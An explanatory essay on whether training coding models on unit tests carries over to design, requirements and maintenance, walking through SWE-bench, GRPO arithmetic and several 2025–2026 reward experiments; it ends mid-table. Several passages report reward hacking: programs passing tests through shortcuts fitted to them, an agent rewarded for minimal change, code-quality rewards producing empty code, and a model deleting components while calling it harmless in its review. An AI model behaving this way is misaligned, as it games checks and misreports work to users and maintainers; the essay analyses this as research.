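# Whether training coding models on unit tests improves the rest of software engineering

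## What training on tests rewards and what it leaves out

Coding models are large language models that write and change software. Most current ones can work as coding agents, which read a project's files, run commands, edit code and look at the output, repeating this until they have a result to submit. Companies first train the model to predict text, much of it code. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

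The obvious way to score code is with a test, a small program that runs the code and checks the result. Strictly, a unit test exercises one small part of a program, but here the term covers any automated test that grades a coding task. Tests are easy to run in huge numbers without human help. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning from unit tests a standard recipe for improving models at writing code. It is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so called because an automatic check supplies the reward.

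Passing tests is only part of a software engineer's job, though. Engineers also interpret vague requests, decide how to structure a program, and try to write code that somebody else can change next year. It is an open question whether training on tests improves that work too, and whether it keeps doing so as test scores rise. Anyone who uses a benchmark score to predict how much engineering a model can take over is assuming an answer to that question.

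### How a pull request becomes a task

For example, an online shop might use one helper function to turn titles into web addresses for its product pages, category pages and blog, so that "Red Shoes" becomes `red-shoes`. A user files an issue, a public report of a problem, saying that links to "Men's Shoes" break because the apostrophe stays in the address. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. It removes the apostrophe and adds tests that expect `mens-shoes` on each kind of page.

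The new tests are fail-to-pass tests. They fail on the old code and should pass after the change, so they check whether the change does what the user asked. The shop's existing test, which checks that "Red Shoes" gives `red-shoes`, is a pass-to-pass test. It passes before the change and must still pass afterwards, so it checks that the change didn't break existing behavior.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from changes of this kind. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged and that resolved an issue and touched test files. They used file names to split each change into a test patch, containing the edits to test files, and a reference solution, containing everything else. They applied the test patch to the old code and ran the tests, then applied the solution and ran them again. They kept the 2,294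 tasks for which everything installed and ran properly and at least one test went from fail to pass. The model gets the issue text and the old code, and it solves the task if its patch applies and all the associated tests pass.

This procedure accounts for some of what the tests leave out. Six tasks in ten have a single fail-to-pass test, while a median of 51 further tests check that earlier behaviour still works, so the grading covers old functions much more thoroughly than the new one. Jimenez and colleagues also excluded tasks whose tests call a function or class introduced by the solution, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. That is fair to the model, but it also removes changes in which inventing a new interface may have been the main design decision.

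Even after the filters, some tasks made no sense as written. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) attributes this to underspecified issues, misleading tests and fragile environments, and reports that OpenAI had professional developers vet a subset of 500 tasks, called SWE-bench Verified. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors that extend the format to Java, to interface bugs with images and to longer tasks.

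Developers build training tasks the same way. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that separates a merged change into a fix and its tests, restores the project to its state before the fix, and packs it into a container with a script whose pass or fail result becomes the reward. The script has to fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code.

### One training step

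Suppose the model attempts the shop's task four times. Each complete attempt is a rollout. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard reward for software agents as binary: 1 if the final patch passes every hidden test, and 0 otherwise. Hidden tests are tests the model cannot see while it works.

A tidy patch corrects the shared helper, while an untidy one leaves the helper alone and pastes a corrected copy into the code for each of the three kinds of page. Visitors see the same addresses either way. Both approaches can also go wrong. A tidy patch might strip hyphens along with apostrophes and break the address of "T-Shirts", and an untidy one might leave out the blog. Suppose the four rollouts are a tidy pass, an untidy pass, a tidy failure and an untidy failure.

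The trainer now needs to know how good each rollout was compared with the others, a quantity called the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, computes it as

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two passes get an advantage of +1 and the two failures get −1. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, and the update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. The tidy rollouts got +1 and −1, as did the untidy ones, so the advantages cancel within each pair. The model learns to fix the apostrophe but gets no net push towards making the fix in one place.

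Training on tests can teach tidiness if tidy code passes more often, even though the reward doesn't measure it. Suppose four of eight rollouts pass and four fail, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. If three of the passing rollouts are tidy but only one of the failing ones is, the tidy rollouts have an average advantage of (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5 and the untidy ones average −0.5, so training reinforces tidiness.

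If the proportions are reversed, so that one tidy rollout passes and three fail, tidy rollouts average −0.5 and the model learns to copy and paste. This is plausible because the tidy patch edits a function that three parts of the program rely on, so a mistake can break any of the pass-to-pass tests that cover them. Pasting code can be safer because it leaves the old helper unchanged for its other callers.

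Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a general result that covers all of these cases. With 0/1 rewards, the GRPO update points from the failing rollouts towards the passing ones, and its length contains the standard deviation as a factor. If tidiness is a yes-or-no mark on each rollout, the same algebra gives

push on tidiness = standard deviation × (share of passes that are tidy − share of failures that are tidy).

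In the favourable example this is 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = +0.25 per rollout in the group, which matches the +0.5 per tidy rollout above, since half the rollouts are tidy. The question about any untested quality therefore starts with a correlation: among attempts at the same task, do those with the quality pass more often? (Only starts, because no network has a dial marked "tidiness". The update moves the probabilities of particular tokens, and how that carries over to other code is an empirical matter. In small groups, chance also produces correlations that should wash out over many tasks.)

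When all eight rollouts pass, the standard deviation of their rewards is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however much the patches differ in quality. A model that passes a task 95% of the time will produce such a group about two times in three. As the model masters a task, it therefore stops learning any tidiness that happened to correlate with passing, and the trainer has to find harder tasks. But test scores on the mastered tasks level off at the same time, so this alone would not make untested skills stop improving while test scores kept rising.

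*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation inflates advantages when nearly all attempts get the same result. If one of eight attempts passes, its advantage is about +2.65, and each failure's is about −0.38. On hard tasks, training therefore strongly reinforces the habits in a lone successful attempt, whether they are good or bad.

Some researchers replace the binary reward with a pass-rate reward, the share of tests passed. This changes the advantages, but the reward still depends only on test results.

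### What falls outside the score

Six months later the shop wants "Café Chairs" to become `cafe-chairs`. This takes one edit after the tidy patch, but after the untidy one somebody has to find and change three copies, and could miss one. The poor design causes this extra work in a different task, long after the trainer rewarded the first patch. In training the extra work usually never comes up, because the next rollout starts from the original project again instead of building on the model's earlier patch.

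Design judgement consists largely of choices whose effects are delayed in this way. An engineer decides where to put a piece of logic, whether to reuse a helper or write a new one, which parts of a program may depend on each other, and when a general solution isn't worth its complexity. Two programs can differ in all these choices and still behave identically when tested.

Understanding requirements is a separate skill, and an engineer can misunderstand them before writing any code. The issue about "Men's Shoes" is a request for a working link. It doesn't mention that some customers may have saved the old address. A thoughtful engineer would ask whether that address should redirect to the new one, but no test in the example checks for a redirect. The Qwen Team write that the intent behind a pull request may depend on offline discussions, past conventions of the project or the expectations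 of its maintainers, and that unit tests cover "only a thin layer of intent". They also found tasks where the tests didn't match the instructions at all, including instructions that refer to private Slack discussions and tests that require a typo in the output. A correct solution to such a task can fail, and the training update then makes the model less likely to produce it.

Maintenance is the daily work of changing existing code. It involves reading what others wrote, altering it without breaking it, removing unused code and explaining the change to reviewers. Tests capture part of this, since pass-to-pass tests penalize patches that break working code, but they don't measure how much harder a patch makes the next change.

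### Three hypotheses

The optimistic hypothesis is that the skills a model learns by training on tests carry over to the rest of software engineering. A model has to understand a program to pass difficult tests on it, and the same understanding should help it design software and interpret requests. This is more plausible for long tasks. If the model must build on its own edits for hours before the tests run, messy code can make it fail them, so some of the harm from the mess appears before the reward is given rather than after. If the hypothesis is right, untested qualities should improve along with test scores even where nobody rewards them, and maintainers should accept a growing share of the patches that pass.

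*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) provides early evidence that training a model to fix issues can improve it on other tasks, but does not show whether training on tests improves design. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters only on fixing issues. Its score on predicting the inputs of short programs rose from 60.5 to 71.6. Its mathematics score rose from 63.2 to 73.7, mostly because it followed the answer format better; under lenient marking, the rise was from 70.9 to 73.7. Its scores on using software libraries did not change. None of these evaluations measured design or maintainability. The reward was also based on the textual similarity between the model's patch and the one the maintainers had merged, rather than on tests, so it directly pushed the model towards human style.

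A more pessimistic hypothesis, which follows from the cases above where the correlation is zero or negative, is that untested skills stall or get worse. If so, the share of passing patches that a maintainer would accept should stay flat or fall as the pass rate rises. Quality should suffer most where the harm appears only after the task ends, as with duplicated code, and least where good practice helps the model finish the current task.

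The remaining hypothesis is that the boundary between what training rewards and what it leaves out moves, because people keep finding ways to score untested qualities. They can write a rubric (a list of criteria) and have another model apply it, or derive scores from users' reactions. The Qwen Team argue that no fixed reward stays effective as models grow stronger, so the scoring system has to keep developing alongside the model. If they are right, a skill should improve soon after somebody finds a workable way to score it, while related skills without a score lag behind. The new scores should also fail from time to time. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes a model that produced empty code or only comments when it was rewarded for code quality alone.

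The hypotheses can all be true, each for different skills. Reading a request carefully helps a model pass tests, so training on tests may well improve that skill in other engineering work too. Avoiding duplicate code may need to be scored separately during training.

### Gap, slower rate and ceiling

People who find that models do worse on real projects than on benchmarks have usually found only a gap between the two, but they often make the much stronger claim that models have "hit a wall". The invented figures below follow four successive models. The first row gives the percentage of tasks where the model passes the tests, and each other row gives a possible history of the percentage where maintainers would accept the patch.

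| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Accepted, constant gap | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Accepted, slower rate | 28 | 32 | 36 | 40 |
| Accepted, ceiling | 36 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three histories end with the same model, which passes the tests on 80% of the tasks and produces acceptable patches for 40%. Studying that model alone shows that tests overstate its usefulness by a factor of two, but not which history produced it. Distinguishing the histories requires applying the same measure to several models or several checkpoints of one training run. To establish a ceiling, the share of acceptable patches must also stay flat for long enough to rule out noise while test scores keep rising.

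The denominator can mislead as well. If maintainers would accept exactly half of the passing patches at every stage, acceptance over all tasks climbs from 25% to 40% as the pass rate goes from 50% to 80%. The product gets more useful while the quality of a typical passing patch stays where it was. (Even that may be too harsh, since the newly solved tasks are probably the harder ones.)

### Why commercial models cannot settle it

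The models with the longest public record are commercial, and their makers do not publish the mix of rewards, but their disclosures suggest that it goes beyond tests. OpenAI (2025) wrote, in an addendum to the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, that it used reinforcement learning to train codex-1, the model behind its first Codex agent, to produce code that mirrors human style and pull request preferences, to follow instructions precisely, and to run tests until they pass. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an investor's account of a conversation with the product's makers, says that training had to teach the model, among other things, to write proper pull request descriptions, match code style and produce mergeable code.

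OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes sources of data and reinforcement learning in general terms. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" next to software code and prose. Outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions how much of the reward came from tests. If a new commercial model writes better-structured code than the last one, the improvement might be spillover from test training, or the developer might have rewarded structure directly. If the code is badly structured, test training may have caused the problem or may only have failed to fix it.

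Experiments that train the same starting model twice and change only the reward avoid this problem. Li and colleagues did this with models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by commercial standards.

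## Experiments that vary the test reward

When every attempt at a problem fails, a binary reward gives the model nothing to learn from. Li and colleagues tested whether a pass-rate reward helps, since it gives partial credit for the tests an attempt does pass.

### Partial credit

Their 3,521 training problems and 403 test problems came from programming contests and similar exercises. In each of 768 training steps, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems. The table shows pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes every test, and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does. RLOO is similar to GRPO, but it compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

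| Model and method | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, partial credit sped up the DeepSeek model's early learning, but the lead disappeared as training went on. By the end, the partial-credit and binary-reward runs solved nearly the same problems, agreeing on 97% of the training set. Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight and switching from partial credit to the binary reward partway through training, but neither gave a clear improvement.

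Their explanation is that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being right. Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum that any unbroken run of numbers in a list can give, and 90 of its 100 tests use only positive numbers. One program adds up the whole list, which is the right answer when every number is positive, so it passes those 90 tests without addressing the problem. Another program uses the correct method but mistakenly starts at the second number. It fails all 90 of those tests and passes, say, 8 of the other 10, although changing one character would fix it.

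If these are the only two attempts, the GRPO formula gives them advantages of +1 and −1, and the model learns to add up the whole list. A binary reward gives both programs 0 and leaves the model unchanged.

Li and colleagues found a real case in a problem about multiplying the entries of a matrix. A brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time and received a larger advantage than a program with a better approach but a logical error. To see how common this was, they took 392 problems on which no attempt had passed every test and asked another model, DeepSeek-R1, to compare the failed attempts with a correct solution. On 318 of the problems, it found both near misses and dead ends, such as attempts that used the wrong algorithm or a shortcut fitted to the tests. On 36.5% of those 318 problems, the best dead end passed more tests than the best near miss.

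On 57.4% of the 392 problems, the pass-rate reward would have reinforced at least one dead end while discouraging at least one near miss. This figure depends heavily on the judge, falling as low as 21.5% when Li and colleagues changed the instructions or used GPT-5.4. The 36.5% figure was steadier, ranging from 28.8% to 37.4%.

For each of the 392 problems, they also made one small training update from the failed attempts and measured whether a known correct solution became more likely. Its probability hardly changed, because the attempts pulled the model in different directions. When they added another correct solution to the failed attempts, the probability rose clearly.

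These experiments all use short, self-contained programs, so they can't show whether training on tests improves design. But they weaken the optimistic argument that passing difficult tests requires understanding. A model can often pass most of the tests without it, and partial credit then rewards the model for doing so.

### Making different tests count

Real projects add another problem, because most of their tests already pass before the agent does anything. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 on issues from Python projects. When the reward was the plain pass rate, the model became worse than before training, and they stopped the run early.

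They trace the collapse to the balance between the penalty for breaking existing behavior and the reward for making progress. When they applied the pass-rate reward to a common set of patches, the average penalty was 3.71 times the average reward. A model can avoid the penalty by changing very little, so counting every test equally unintentionally rewarded caution. Shortly before the run ended, 58.3% of the positive advantage went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged.

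Their alternative, CodeLift, is meant to count behaviors instead of tests. The model produces eight patches for an issue, and the trainer runs every test on every patch. It groups tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches, since they may well check the same thing. It also treats patches with identical results as one kind of patch. Each test group has a weight proportional to the share of patch kinds that fail it, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. A patch's score is the total weight of the groups it passes.

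One example is an issue in pandas, a Python library for data analysis. A patch should make three internal classes trigger a warning when used and remove them from a module's list of names, but an existing function for building data blocks must keep working. Two of the eight patches did the following.

| Tested behavior | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings (3 tests) | 0.375 | passes | fails |
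| List of names (1 test) | 0.375 | fails | passes |
| Building blocks (1 test) | 0.250 | fails | passes |
| Other behavior (4 tests) | 0 | passes | passes |
| **Pass-rate reward** | | 7/9 = 0.78 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| **CodeLift reward** | | 0.375 | 0.625 |

For example, four kinds of patch would produce these weights if three failed the warnings, three failed the list of names and two failed to build blocks. The failure shares would be 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, and dividing each by their sum of 2 gives the weights in the table. Patch A has the higher pass rate because the warnings happen to have three tests, but CodeLift scores patch B higher because it gets two of the three behaviors right. The four tests that every patch passes get no weight, so as the model improves, the weight shifts to the behaviors it still gets wrong.

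CodeLift also scores the code at points where the agent stopped to run its own tests. In one rollout on NumPy, a library for numerical computing, an early edit passed all eight tests and a later rewrite broke five of them. Scoring only the final patch would have discouraged both edits, but CodeLift rewarded the early one.

On SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 was 26.00% before training, 34.63% after training with the binary reward and 38.30% with CodeLift. The best of the other partial-credit schemes reached 35.55%. On the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which involve more complex changes across several files, pass@1 was 16.54% with the binary reward, 19.50% with the best other scheme and 20.16% with CodeLift. The 95% interval for CodeLift's gain over the binary reward on Verified is 2.1 to 5.3 points, but it accounts only for variation between issues. Xu and colleagues trained this model once with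 each reward, so some of the difference could be due to chance variation in training.

If the gain is real, a plateau in test scores may sometimes come from how the trainer adds up the results rather than from a limit on what the model can learn from the tests. CodeLift doesn't help with untested qualities, though, since it gives the shop's tidy and untidy patches the same full score.

### Rewarding the agent's own tests

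An agent working on a real issue can't see the hidden tests, so it often writes its own to check its patch. If it has misunderstood the issue, its test may contain the same misunderstanding, and a wrong patch can pass. Writing tests that catch mistakes is a separate skill, and a reward for correct patches encourages that skill only to the extent that it improves the patches.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, measured this skill with and without a reward for it. They first trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct to imitate 5,061 examples of agents working on issues. They then ran several versions of reinforcement learning on the resulting model, using the same issues and the same numbers of updates and rollouts. They evaluated the results on 270 SWE-bench Verified issues held out of training, although they had studied the original model's failures on those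 issues while developing the method.

Pass@1 is the share of issues for which the model's first patch passes the benchmark's hidden tests. To measure *verifier precision*, Mohsin and colleagues had the model write tests and ran them on a fixed collection of right and wrong patches, counting a patch as right if it passed the hidden tests. Precision is the share of patches accepted by the model's tests that are right. In the table below, an assertion is a line in a test that specifies the result the code must give.

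| Training | pass@1 | Verifier precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2 | 26.8 |
| Reward for correct patches only | 39.6 | 28.5 |
| Also one overall score for the test | 40.7 | 38.4 |
| Also credit for the assertions that catch bugs | 43.0 | 41.7 |
| Same amount of credit, spread evenly over assertions | 41.5 | 38.0 |
| Same amount of credit, shuffled among assertions | 40.0 | 31.5 |

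Rewarding only correct patches added 4.4 points to pass@1 and 1.7 to precision. The full reward added 7.8 points to pass@1 and 14.9 to precision. With 270 issues, one point of pass@1 is fewer than three issues, so the small differences in pass@1 don't mean much. The differences in precision are much larger.

To score a test, the trainer plants bugs in the agent's patch, producing eight altered versions, some with fixed rules and others with a separate language model. It discards any version that still passes the hidden tests and adds failed patches from other rollouts on the same issue. The test earns credit for the share of these wrong patches it catches, plus a bonus for catching them all. It loses credit if it accepts a wrong patch from the agent or rejects a correct one. A correct patch earns enough reward that a rollout with one always outscores a rollout without one.

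The full reward also reinforces the specific assertions that catch bugs. Assertions that catch the same bug share the credit, so repeating a check adds little reward. The shuffled control gave the same total bonus but reached only 31.5% precision, which shows that this targeting matters. The median test had no assertions before reinforcement learning and 11 after training with the full reward.

Better tests also led to more resolved issues. Mohsin and colleagues kept the original model for writing patches but used the trained one to write tests, and the share of issues resolved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%. When they reduced the weight on correct patches in training, precision rose further, to 43.2%, but pass@1 fell to 38.9%.

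Training on correct patches alone may still have improved test writing. Mohsin and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct patches that the tests accept and the share of wrong patches that they reject. It rose from 72.5% to 76.0% when they rewarded only correct patches, and to 83.7% with the full reward. The simpler reward thus achieved about a third of the full reward's gain in balanced accuracy, compared with about a tenth of its gain in precision.

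The reported precision of 28.5% after correctness-only training doesn't quite match the acceptance and rejection rates, which would imply about 32% if both measures were totals over the same patches. Averaging precision issue by issue might explain the difference. Either way, the skill improved much more slowly when it wasn't rewarded directly, though a single before-and-after comparison doesn't show a limit to how far it could improve.

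### Training a separate test writer

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses separately trained copies of one model, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, to write tests and repair code. The test agent writes a test from the issue without seeing any attempted patch, and the repair agent can't change the test. A test counts as successful if it fails on the original code and passes with the project's own fix.

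Before training, the model wrote a successful test for only 22.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, although it could resolve 61.2% of them. Some of that gap probably comes from invalid submissions rather than poor judgment about what to test. Training it to imitate 5,000 attempts by another model raised the figure to 39.6%, and doubling the number of examples brought no further gain. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. The reward required each test to fail on the original code and pass on the fixed code, and was higher for tests that better distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones.

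Poor tests made the repair agent worse. It resolved 61.2% of issues without tests, 57.3% with tests from the untrained model, and 64.1% with tests from the trained model. After Tao and colleagues trained the repair agent too, it resolved 68.3% of issues alone and 72.6% with the trained test agent, though using the test agent requires extra computation.

Since each copy learns only one job, these results don't show how much repair training would improve test writing. They do support the finding that rewarding test writing directly can improve it a great deal, under some conditions. When Tao and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the reward stayed low and erratic, probably because most attempts failed in the same way and gave the model little to compare. When they used examples from GPT-5.6-sol with the reasoning removed, reinforcement learning raised success only from 35.4% to 36.2%.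 The teacher and the presence of reasoning both changed, so it's unclear which mattered. The skill also carried over unevenly to other programming languages. After training only on Python, the test agent succeeded on 66.7% of Rust issues but 2.4% of Java issues.

Test writing suits this approach well because a program can check the results. The trainer can plant a bug and see within seconds whether the test catches it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports a similar success with proofs that code meets its specification, which a program can also check. On new tasks from DafnyBench, a benchmark for such proofs, the share of generated code that passed the check rose from 66.1% to 93.5%.

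Design is harder to check than test writing, because the shop's copy-pasted code contains no bug for a test to catch. The experiments on test writing show that a model can be capable of learning a skill that its reward mostly leaves out. They don't establish whether anyone can score design well enough to teach it the same way.

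## Reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-written coding tasks

The best evidence so far that training on tests teaches broader habits comes from an experiment on a much larger model. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a Moonshot AI coding model with about a trillion parameters. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, and the tasks came from its own collections. They conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" rather than facts about particular kinds of software.

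### The tasks and the reward

In 1,000 of the 1,700 expert-written tasks, the agent gets a real code repository and a request for a change. As in SWE-bench, hidden fail-to-pass tests and pass-to-pass tests grade the result, but the request is a detailed specification instead of a user's issue. The specification lists requirements that a test can check one by one, including edge cases, exact interfaces, output formats and what must stay the same. In the other 700 tasks, the agent works at a command line to produce a specific result, which a hidden program then inspects.

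The reward for a repository task is the share of requested checks passed, or zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. Terminal tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, so their reward is just the share of checks passed.

Suppose a request has 12 checks and the repository has 100 pass-to-pass tests. The table compares three rewards for four invented rollouts. The last column gives the advantage under Surge's reward, calculated with GRPO's formula.

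| Rollout | Requested checks passed | Existing tests passed | Binary reward | Plain pass rate | Surge reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, but breaks an old feature | 12 | 99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Mostly complete | 9 | 100 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.75 | +1.63 |
| Barely started | 3 | 100 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0 |
| No change | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | −0.82 |

The binary reward gives the model nothing to learn from here, and the plain pass rate favors the patch that broke something. Surge's reward reinforces the mostly complete patch. It also avoids a problem Xu and colleagues had, where a plain pass rate taught the model to change as little as possible, because an agent that does nothing gets no reward. However, a finished feature with one small regression scores no better than an empty patch.

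Mehta and colleagues argue that partial credit matters most on hard tasks, where all eight rollouts in a group often fail. Li and colleagues found no lasting benefit from partial credit on contest problems, where a program with the wrong method can pass most of the tests. Surge's specifications may make partial credit more informative, since passing another check often means meeting another requirement. But Mehta and colleagues didn't train a second model with a binary reward, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from partial credit rather than the tasks.

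### Higher scores on six benchmarks

Mehta and colleagues trained the model for about one pass through the tasks, then compared it with the original model on six benchmarks. DeepSWE tasks involve adding features to existing projects, with reference solutions that add 668 lines on average. The Terminal-Bench benchmarks consist of difficult command-line tasks, and version 4 is a corrected edition of version 3. SWE-Marathon tasks involve building complete systems, which takes hours.

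| Benchmark | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

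Three of the intervals include zero, and on SWE-Marathon the number of solved tasks rose only from one to five. Together, though, the results are hard to explain by chance in the evaluation. A pooled test that counts Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 only once gives p < 0.001. DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon and the newer Terminal-Bench versions came out after Surge had collected its training tasks, and the pooled gain on those benchmarks is also significant (p = 0.004). The median number of steps also fell after training, from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3.

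Mehta and colleagues ran the trained model once on each benchmark. They also trained it only once, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. They used public figures for two of the "before" scores. For DeepSWE, the public figure makes the gain look smaller, because the original model solved only 26.5% of the tasks when they ran it themselves. They didn't run the original model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so a difference in setup could explain part of that gain.

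That weakens the evidence that the improvement carries over to a new harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. In training, the agent worked in a simple loop where it could only run shell commands, and four of the benchmarks used a similar loop. Only Terminal-Bench 2.1, with its borrowed baseline, and SWE-Marathon, with its four extra tasks, used a different kind of harness.

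Surge has a commercial interest in showing that a small set of expert tasks works well, but Mehta and colleagues limited their room to pick favorable results. They report that they ran no other benchmarks, decided in advance to use the final checkpoint, and found no overlap between the training tasks and the benchmarks.

### Four changes in how the model worked

To find out what the model had learned, Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts at the same task, one from before training and one from after. They describe four changes.

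The trained model was better at meeting every requirement of a task. One task in FastAPI, a Python framework for web services, listed 20 requirements. The eighteenth was a component that tracks requests and has two methods, `get_stats()` and `reset_stats()`. The original model built nearly everything correctly but wrote these two as free-standing functions. It passed 121 of the 137 target tests, and the other 16 failed because they called the functions as methods of the component. The trained model wrote them as methods and passed all 137.

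The trained model also tested what the specification asked for instead of what it had built. In another task, default parameter values had to work in both named and anonymous functions. The original model wrote code that handled only anonymous functions, then tested only those. The trained model started with the specification's example of a named function, then tried several other forms to find one that would fail.

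The third change was that the trained model took more care to preserve existing behavior. One task was to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, while keeping their visible elements and analytics. The original model stopped the shifting partly by deleting two components, and called the deletion harmless in its final review. The trained model first noted what had to stay and then found a way to keep it.

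Finally, the trained model built independent checks when the task didn't supply any. In a task to solve a two-dimensional physics equation, the original model treated the problem as effectively one-dimensional and checked its program against data based on the same assumption. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and checked whether its program recovered that solution. This revealed an instability that it could fix before submitting. In a SWE-Marathon task that called for a decompressor, it first wrote a compressor to produce test files.

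Mehta and colleagues link each habit to a feature of the training. A model loses part of the reward if it leaves out a requirement, and all of it if it breaks an existing feature. The model can't see the grading tests, so writing thorough tests of its own helps it catch more of its mistakes and score higher.

### Do the examples show a general change?

The evidence for these habits is much weaker than the evidence for the scores. The pairs came from tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed, so in every pair the original had made a mistake that the trained model avoided. Two runs of the same model would produce similar pairs. If a model passes each of 100 tasks half the time, its second run will pass about 25 tasks that its first run failed. Someone who read only those 25 pairs would conclude that the second run came from a more careful engineer.

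Mehta and colleagues don't say how often each habit appeared. Counting the habits in a random sample of attempts, without knowing which model made them, would be a fairer test, as would reading the tasks that the original model passed and the trained one failed.

They do give figures for all 83 of the original model's failed attempts in their own DeepSWE run. The median failure passed 86% of the target tests, which supports the idea that the model often came close and missed a detail. But 84% of the failures broke no existing tests, so only about 13 involved a regression that the tests caught. The trained model solved 19 more tasks than the original, so greater care with existing features can't explain the whole gain. They give no matching breakdown of the trained model's 64 failures, which would show whether it misses fewer details even when it fails.

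All four habits, if they are real, help a model pass tests. The reward directly covers two of them, meeting the stated requirements and preserving existing behavior. Writing better tests and building independent checks are closer to spillover, because the reward doesn't score the agent's own tests. In the experiment by Mohsin and colleagues, that kind of spillover was much smaller than the gain from rewarding the tests directly. Kimi may have improved more, but nobody measured the quality of its tests across all its attempts.

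The FastAPI example isn't evidence of better design, because the specification already stated where the code belonged and the model only had to retain that instruction. The evidence on understanding requirements is limited in the same way. The trained model became better at keeping track of 20 written requirements, which is useful, but working out unwritten requirements is a different skill.

Nobody judged the design or readability of the patches. Kimi solved 439 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks before training and 474 after, so the two versions must have solved at least 182 of the same tasks. Engineers could have compared the two passing patches for each of these without knowing which version wrote which. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether training made Kimi's patches tidier, messier or neither.

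### Transfer to less structured work

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied how far the benefits of test training usually spread across mathematics, code, and questions about law, finance and medicine. They call mathematics and code *structured* because solutions follow definite logical steps in a precise notation. They call the other questions *unstructured* because answering them takes interpretation, background knowledge and a tolerance for ambiguity.

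They first used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by an average of 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but fell by 0.27 on the unstructured questions. Some of the gains probably have little to do with reasoning. One 7-billion-parameter model solved 0.5% of the problems in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, before reinforcement learning and 76.8% after. A coding model that fails nearly every simple exercise is more likely to be answering in the wrong format than to be unable to solve the problems.

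The 18 models also differed in their data and training methods, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or general knowledge, with a binary reward each time. The model trained on mathematics improved at code, but the one trained on code didn't reliably improve at mathematics, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.7% to 70.0%. Both models did worse overall on the unstructured questions after training.

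They also tested a model at regular points during mathematics training. The table shows how much its accuracy had changed since the start, in percentage points.

| Training steps | Mathematics | All other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.74 | −0.31 |
| 400 | +4.14 | −0.86 |
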